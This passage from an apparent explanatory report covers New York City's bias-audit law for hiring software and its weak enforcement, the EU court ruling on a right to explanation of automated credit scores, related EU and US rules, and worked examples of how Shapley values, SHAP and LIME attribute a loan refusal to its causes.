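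The employer must post a summary of the audit's results on its website, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

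### How to calculate the impact ratio

The impact ratio compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the software selects 40 of the women and 90 of the men. The selection rates are 20 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York sets no minimum ratio. According to Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law*, the city told employers that Local Law 144 doesn't require them to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

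The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so Hispanic women, for example, have their own figure. Amsterdam's totals did not include figures for such combinations.

Some tools only give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the two scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 25 applicants, and these are 5 women and 20 men, the selection rates are 2.5 percent for women and 6.7 percent for men, and their ratio is 0.38.

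Another problem is that when there are few applicants, a single selection can change the ratio a lot. If a tool selects 4 of 20 women and 9 of 30 men, the ratio is again 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83. The rules don't require the auditor to report how much of a gap might be due to chance.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio measures who gets selected, not whether the software chooses well. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 if enough people applied, but it would be useless for finding good employees. A hiring test's validity is how well it predicts job performance, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to measure it.

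The ratio also doesn't measure mistakes. In the first example, it would be 0.67 whether only 40 of the 200 women could do the job or 80 could and the software wrongly rejected half of them. Amsterdam could re-examine flagged applications to find mistakes, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

The city doesn't require audits to compare applicants by age or disability. Software that rejected everyone over 50 could have a ratio of 1 for every group in the audit if the applicants over 50 were spread evenly across those groups. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The calculation also excludes applicants who didn't state their sex or race, because the city doesn't allow auditors to infer these characteristics.

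The ratio an employer publishes may be a poor measure of its own selections. Several employers can share one audit based on their pooled records, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a small employer's software selects 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.33. A large employer uses the same product and selects 900 of 3,000 women and 900 of 3,000 men. Together they select 910 of 3,100 women and 930 of 3,100 men, so the small employer could post a ratio of 0.98. The auditor may also use records from only one region or period if the summary discloses it.

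The calculation doesn't show why a gap exists. With only a table of past hiring decisions, the auditor can't change an applicant's gender and rescore them, as the reporters did in Rotterdam. Rejected candidates also can't learn from the notice or the audit why they were rejected. The notice describes only what the software assesses in general, and the audit shows only how often the software selected people like them.

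### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, was the first large study of compliance. 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring its obligations. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

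Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring software treats the groups fairly equally, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them. They had some reason to, since a low ratio is useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wants to sue. Since December 2025, state law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend it (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary, and that a less discriminatory one wouldn't work. That defence depends on the tool's validity, which the city's audit doesn't cover.

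The fines for having no audit are modest by comparison, at $500 to $1,500 according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the city finds out.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called it "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, reviewed documents and ran practical tests.

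DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements.

The department otherwise relied on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. By comparison, DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* records 2,494 complaints about workplace laws in 2025, including 525 about protected time off. Workers usually know when an employer has refused them a day off, but the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), points out that applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Even those who did know might have struggled to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline,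 operators sent only three to the right place.

Six months before the Comptroller's report, Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, cited the low number of complaints while defending an "education-first" approach to the city council (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. But two complaints are weak evidence of compliance, because failing to tell applicants about the software is itself a violation and keeps them from complaining.

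### What the city has done since

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The division should help with the lack of expertise that Mayuga described, although it will also work on pricing, subscriptions and other matters.

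On October 1, 2026, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate, but there is little sign yet of cases under it. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) mentions recent actions against rental car and self-storage companies but none over hiring software. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

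The department's largest recent case suggests how it might get better evidence. In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over its treatment of delivery workers. It must also set up a system for workers to send information about their trips directly to DCWP, so the department won't have to rely on the company's account. Job applicants would have less to report, since they rarely see what the software did.

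### Whether a narrow test is easier to enforce

The best argument for the impact ratio is its simplicity. Two auditors with the same records should get the same answer, and an official with no training in machine learning can see whether an employer has posted it. A requirement to assess validity, or to explain each rejection, would leave far more room for argument. The calculation can even be automated. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) did this for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, as they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, but they still ran into problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the ratio.

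The record only partly supports this argument. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential violations than DCWP did, which suggests that a competent inspector can enforce at least part of the law. A broader audit would probably have gone no better in a department without experts. But the simple formula only helps once an employer accepts that the law applies to it, and most of the employers that Wright and colleagues studied had posted nothing. To show that one of them broke the law, an inspector must establish that it uses such software and how much weight it gives the output, neither of which appears on a website.

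DCWP could use its subpoena power to ask. The city could also keep the simple calculation but drop the test of how much weight an employer gives the score, so that the law covered every employer that scores applicants with software. An inspector could then use an employer's contract with the vendor to establish that it needed an audit, without reconstructing how its recruiters made decisions.

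## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

New York's law on hiring software doesn't entitle applicants to know why the software rejected them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case on what the explanation should include began in Austria, where a phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month.

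### A very good score and a refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, calls the woman only CK in its judgment on her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The phone operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. The assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her.

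Dun & Bradstreet had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the company had reached its forecast of her behaviour. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing more. CK asked Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, to act. The council replied that the company had already done enough, so she took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court.

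More seriously, that court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK was untrue. The information she had received, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay even 10 euros a month.

### What the expert wanted her to have

To enforce the 2019 decision, the Vienna court had to specify what Dun & Bradstreet must do. It appointed an expert, who said that CK should receive at least:

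- the personal data that the company had turned into scoring factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company would have to give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

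The list matters because a person can't verify a formula from a single score. Suppose CK's values were 80 for age, 50 for address and 20 for sex. Her score would be 50 whether the company averaged the three values or used only her address. Another customer with values of 80, 20 and 50 would score 50 under the averaging rule but 20 under the address rule, so that customer's record would show which of the two the company used. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that applicants who pool their records can rarely check an explanation that covers only a small group of similar people. A formula that covers everyone is much easier to check, since any customer's record might show that it is false.

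But the other customers' scores were those customers' personal data, and Dun & Bradstreet regarded its method as a trade secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to see and whether she had to be able to verify it.

### When the GDPR applies to a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

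Dun & Bradstreet had supplied only a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. If the score didn't count as a decision, CK might have had no right to know the logic behind it. The Court of Justice put her case on hold while it considered a similar question about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Since the SCHUFA judgment in December 2023, Article 22 has covered an agency's score if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

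### The ruling of February 2025

The main question in CK's case was what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. People are entitled to this information, but scholars disagreed about whether that gave them a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. As Górski notes, the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble.

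The Court began by comparing translations. The Dutch word for "meaningful" emphasises usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance. The English and German words can refer to either how easy the information is to understand or its value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

The Court then reasoned that people need the information mainly to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in the person's own case. Some national courts had required less. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had held in 2023 that a company only has to disclose the weights it gives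 to factors across all cases, which is a global explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company can't satisfy the duty just by sending the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complicated. The ruling doesn't stop Dun & Bradstreet from sending CK the formula, which was central to the expert's list, but the company would have to include a plain explanation.

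The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, adds that the person must understand how the company used the data, which is a more demanding standard. The press release isn't binding, but the judgment's references to procedure and principles suggest the same standard.

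The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result. The company might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Most people could follow this counterfactual explanation much more easily than the expert's formula and list of scores. But CK couldn't check it herself, because she would need to run the company's model with the changed data. Someone with the right skills could use the formula and scores to catch a false account.

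The Court also considered possible reasons why CK's good score contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to send her the profile it made for the phone operator, she was entitled to that profile. If the company had produced two different results, it had to explain the difference and how it had reached the one used to refuse her the contract.

### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine that it is accurate. The Court of Justice didn't answer this directly, but it held that CK could check the accuracy of her personal data under another part of Article 15, and that the explanation must describe what the company actually did. It didn't say that she must receive enough material to prove that an explanation is false.

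The Court was clearer about what happens when a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

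The Vienna judges had raised the possibility of disclosure to an authority partly so that the authority could verify the company's account, but the Court's answer mentions only the weighing of interests. An authority with the formula and the other customers' scores could carry out the check the expert had designed, and Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand any information it needs for its tasks. However, the ruling doesn't require the authority to carry out the check. Without it, a person in CK's position still has to trust the company unless the explanation happens to contradict something else she knows, as it did here.

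### Two newer European rights

Two more recent EU laws also give people a right to an explanation, each for a different set of decisions.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | May 2018 |
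| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most types of high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with a possible exemption for existing systems |

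The Consumer Credit Directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR because the automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment, so a bank can't avoid the duty by having a loan officer make the final decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the bank to review the assessment. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. It covers credit agreements, so CK would probably still have to rely on the GDPR if her 10 euros a month paid only for phone service.

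The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list covers many fields, including employment and education, and Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, points out that it also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person affected by a decision has this right only if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision has to explain it, even if another company built the system. The full text is on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

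However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, likewise says in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR's right does. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect.

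Article 86 could make the most difference when a person decides with a system's help. Suppose a recruiter gives a hiring tool's score the same weight as an interview. New York's audit law wouldn't cover the tool, and the rejection probably wouldn't count as solely automated under the GDPR. Article 86 might still apply, since it requires only that the decision be made "on the basis of the output" and sets no minimum weight. But BEUC itself describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, so employers may well dispute how much weight is enough.

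BEUC argues that the reasoning in CK's case should also determine what Article 86 requires. It says explanations should help people exercise their other rights, including the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that enforces the AI Act. It also wants the Commission to issue guidelines telling organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly give reasons if they refuse a request.

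The link to complaints makes sense, but BEUC expects too much when it hopes that explanations will reveal breaches such as biased data. As in Amsterdam, accurate reasons for one decision may not show that the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

### Whether the 2026 amendments postponed Article 86

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, and much of the coverage concerned that delay, but it did not delay the right to an explanation.

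Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from August 2, 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that build and use them. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027, for the systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and neither the Omnibus nor the list of exceptions mentions it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus didn't change the dates of obligations it didn't specifically address. Article 86 therefore began to apply on August 2, 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry had given consumers in a manual (Sozialministerium, 2025).

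But few people may be able to use this right yet. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, in Chapter III, Section 1, doesn't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before then. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that the annex isn't part of Chapter III.

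The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators, including organisations that only use a system, if their high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the Chapter III rules start to apply and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act apart from its list of banned practices, so an employer that keeps using an unchanged hiring tool from 2025 might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

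The exemption could arguably be read more narrowly. The Omnibus's preamble describes it as a way to give developers time and to spare existing products from new certification. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes it similarly. Neither purpose requires an employer to withhold reasons from a rejected applicant. But the wording of Article 111 favours the employer, and a court may have to decide.

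### Principal reasons in American law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused borrower to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal ones. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the reasons or tell the borrower how to request them. It can't just say that the borrower fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network assessed the application. Because the right to specific reasons is in the Act itself, regulators can't abolish it by changing their guidance.

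The official commentary on Regulation B calls for much less detail than CK's expert did. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the borrower. The lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the borrower. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender can choose how to identify the most important ones, and different methods may produce different lists.

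An American borrower therefore gets a short answer without having to go to court. It may reveal an error, such as someone else's missed payment. It usually won't show how much would have to change for the lender to approve the loan, which a counterfactual would do. The borrower also has no better way than CK had to find out whether the listed reasons mattered most.

### Whether people need a justification instead

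Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, thinks that even an accurate technical explanation isn't enough. Górski's argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) and the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge's mood or intuition may influence a ruling, but the parties expect the judge to state the facts, cite the law and connect the two by argument, not to describe those influences or the neural activity behind them.

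In Górski's view, methods for explaining AI describe only the discovery. Developers designed them to find faults in models, and a list of numerical weights doesn't tell a refused borrower how to respond. A company that sends one may formally comply with the law without helping the borrower, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A bank should instead set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how they lead to the refusal. It shouldn't be able to justify the refusal just by citing a credit agency, just as Polish judges, who often follow expert witnesses' opinions, can't justify a ruling only by saying that the expert decided the matter.

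Górski finds support for this in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, companies should also explain why they consider each category of data relevant, which nobody can work out from the model's weights alone.

One problem with the argument is that a justification can be persuasive without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness applies here. A bank could justify a refusal by citing the applicant's low income when the model's output had in fact depended on their postcode. The Vienna court believed that the account CK received didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal. If so, a better-argued account of the wrong assessment wouldn't have helped her. The Court of Justice required an explanation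 of the principles "actually applied". Górski discusses the SCHUFA judgment but not this one.

A justification can also protect a secret model from scrutiny. Górski mentions COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Courts allowed its workings to remain secret because there was a separate rationale for the decision. The defendant can then contest the stated reasons but can't find out whether the score was wrong.

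The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. An appeal court can overturn a ruling if the stated reasons don't support it, so the reasons constrain the judge, but a bank's model would produce the same score whatever justification the bank wrote afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications from the case data and the output of technical methods, supported by a layer of logical rules, but acknowledges that such models invent facts. An invented justification might be harder to spot than a confusing list of weights.

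Some technical explanations do give people something to act on. In one of Górski's own examples, an applicant learns that cancelling their credit cards would reverse a refusal. In another, the applicant learns that the model discriminates by age, which they could use in court. Górski's evidence that such methods confuse people comes largely from lawyers, some of whom looked at text in which software had highlighted the most relevant parts. These findings are a weak guide to how a borrower would respond to a plain sentence about what would have changed the decision. Górski's objection is strongest against sending people raw technical output, which the Court of Justice has also rejected.

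Górski is right that even a faithful explanation may leave out what the borrower most needs to dispute. Suppose a bank truthfully tells someone that it would have approved their loan if they had lived in another district. They now know what caused the refusal, but not why their district should count. The Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The bank would have to argue that a district qualifies and show evidence that it helps predict repayment. The borrower could challenge that argument without seeing the model, but would first need a truthful explanation to learn that the district had counted against them.

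## How the reasons for one refused loan are computed

A lender has to work out how much each fact about a borrower mattered before it can give the main reasons for a refusal. This is easy if every fact has a fixed effect on the score. In many models, though, the effect of one fact depends on others, and there are several defensible ways to measure each fact's contribution. Shapley values divide the score among the facts, LIME fits a simpler model to cases near the applicant's, and a counterfactual search looks for a change that would reverse the decision. These methods can give different reasons for the same refusal even when they are all applied correctly.

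### An invented applicant

In an invented example, a bank's model gives 700 points to an applicant with no problems on their record, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 615. The model subtracts 20 points for low income, 30 for high debt and 50 for late payments. It subtracts a further 40 if the applicant has both low income and high debt. Nora has all three problems, so her score is 700 − 20 − 30 − 50 − 40 = 560, and the bank refuses her.

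The table shows the model's score for every combination of Nora's problems.

| Problems | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | Approve |
| Low income | 680 | Approve |
| High debt | 670 | Approve |
| Late payments | 650 | Approve |
| Low income and late payments | 630 | Approve |
| High debt and late payments | 620 | Approve |
| Low income and high debt | 610 | Refuse |
| All three | 560 | Refuse |

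Late payments account for 50 of the 140 points that Nora lost. The other 90 are harder to divide, because 40 of them come from income and debt jointly. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a separate term for the joint effect of two factors, but a refusal letter usually lists each factor separately.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Several researchers applied the idea to predictions before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of a method called SHAP.

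The calculation for Nora starts with a person who has none of her problems and adds the problems one at a time. Low income lowers the score by 20 points if it is added before high debt, and by 60 if it is added afterwards, because it then also triggers the joint penalty. The Shapley value of a problem is the average number of points it takes off over all possible orders.

| Order | Income | Debt | Late payments |
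|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | −20 | −70 | −50 |
| Income, late payments, debt | −20 | −70 | −50 |
| Late payments, income, debt | −20 | −70 | −50 |
| Debt, income, late payments | −60 | −30 | −50 |
| Debt, late payments, income | −60 | −30 | −50 |
| Late payments, debt, income | −60 | −30 | −50 |
| Average | −40 | −50 | −50 |

The general formula for the share of feature i is:

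φ(i) = the sum over all sets S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The term v(S) is the score of a person who has Nora's values for the features in S and the starting person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

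For income, S can be empty, debt alone, late payments alone, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives:

(1/3 × −20) + (1/6 × −60) + (1/6 × −20) + (1/3 × −60) = −40

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo wanted a method for explaining credit refusals. Their paper, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), derives the same weights from first principles.

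The argument for Shapley values is that they are the only shares that satisfy four axioms:

- Local accuracy: the starting score and the shares add up to the applicant's score. For Nora, 700 − 40 − 50 − 50 = 560.
- Missingness: a problem that the applicant doesn't have gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before in every combination, its share can't fall.
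- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.

Nora's case suggests that symmetry is needed, although Lundberg and Lee consider it redundant. If the bank always added income first, then debt, then late payments, the shares would be −20, −70 and −50. These shares satisfy the first three axioms but assign the whole joint penalty to debt only because debt was added second.

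Half of the 40 points attributed to Nora's income come from a convention for splitting a penalty that neither her income nor her debt would have caused alone. The axioms therefore don't prove that her income actually lowered her score by 40 points.

### The choice of baseline

Nora's shares also depend on the baseline, the person the bank compares her with. Suppose the bank uses someone with a low income but no other problems, who scores 680. Nora's income is the same as this person's, so its share is 0. High debt now lowers the score by 70 points in every order, because the baseline already includes the low income needed to trigger the joint penalty. Late payments still lower it by 50.

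| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Late payments | Nora's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 700 | −40 | −50 | −50 | 560 |
| Low income only | 680 | 0 | −70 | −50 | 560 |

Both rows are correct. The first explains why Nora scored lower than someone with a clean record, and the second explains why she scored lower than someone else with a low income. SHAP usually compares the applicant with a group and averages the results. If half the group had no problems and half had only a low income, the average baseline score would be 690 and Nora's shares would be −20, −60 and −50.

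*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on America's Regulation B from the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), accepts two baselines for picking the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

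According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a baseline with the best or nearly the best value of every feature. They consider a percentile, such as the median, more reasonable. Another option is the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant, but this gives each applicant a different baseline, which may be hard to explain to customers.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula from their simulation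 changed it for only about 7 percent.

In the most pronounced case, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of their available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, the overdue account was the leading reason. The similar applicants had all been late with payments too, but on average they used only 27 percent of their credit, so comparing the applicant with them made credit use the leading reason. Someone checking a list of reasons therefore needs to know the baseline as well as the model. *Do not explain without context* (2021) similarly found that one applicant's SHAP explanation changed depending on whether the applicant was compared with all customers, those who had repaid or those who had defaulted.

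### How SHAP estimates the shares

For a model with n features, a program must score 2^n combinations to compute the exact shares. That is only eight for Nora's three features, but more than a million for 20. The program can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. Suppose it draws ten orders for Nora, and income comes before debt in six of them. It would estimate income's share as −(6 × 20 + 4 × 60)/10 = −36 and debt's as −54, instead of the exact −40 and −50. A larger sample would usually reduce the error.

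The program also needs a way to handle features it hasn't added yet, since most models can't score a record with blanks. In principle, SHAP uses the average score of people who share the applicant's values for the features added so far. In practice, programs often fill the blanks with values from people in a reference group, as if the features were independent. When features are correlated, this can create records of people who could hardly exist, which is a source of error.

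A program can calculate the shares much faster when the model is made of decision trees. Nora's bank could write its model as the sum of two trees. The first uses income and debt and returns 0, −20, −30 or −90. The second uses late payments and returns 0 or −50. Each input's total share is the sum of its shares in the individual trees, so a program can handle the trees one at a time. In the first tree, income gets the average of −20 and −60, and debt gets the average of −30 and −70. In the second, late payments get the full −50. The shares are again −40 for income, −50 for debt and −50 for late payments.

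This saves a lot of computation for a large model. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs, so the number of possible combinations of inputs has 95 digits. But each of its 500 trees contained at most nine questions and therefore used at most nine inputs. For one baseline, a program could go through every combination within each tree in no more than 500 × 2^9 = 256,000 steps.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes Tree SHAP, an algorithm that avoids listing even those combinations. As it moves down a tree, it tracks what proportion of all combinations would reach each end point. Its running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of end points in a tree and D is the depth. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the time further. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated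 that a method designed for any kind of model would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions in their study of kidney patients. The tree method was several orders of magnitude faster for moderately sized models, and it has no sampling error.

However, the results are exact only for a particular way of handling the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that Tree SHAP can either use the proportions of training cases that took each branch of the tree or fill in values from a reference dataset. The two methods give different shares when features are correlated, so two analysts using the same software could explain the same prediction differently.

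### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works for any model that an analyst can query. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, gets the model's score for each and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to the weighted scores, usually one that adds up the fixed effects of a few features, and presents those effects as the explanation.

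Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g matches the original model f near the case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty so that g can use at most a chosen number of features. The mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = the sum over altered copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

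π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original case x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For Nora, suppose the program scores each of the eight combinations once, and each problem a copy removes cuts its weight to a quarter. If g can use all three features, the best fit attributes 52 points to income, 62 to debt and 50 to late payments. Income now ranks above late payments, unlike under SHAP. If every copy had the same weight, the fitted effects would be 40, 50 and 50, the same as the Shapley values. If almost all the weight were on Nora and the copies that remove just one problem, the effects would approach 60, 70 and 50, the points she would gain by solving each problem alone. The explanation therefore depends on how the analyst defines "close", just as SHAP's depends on the baseline.

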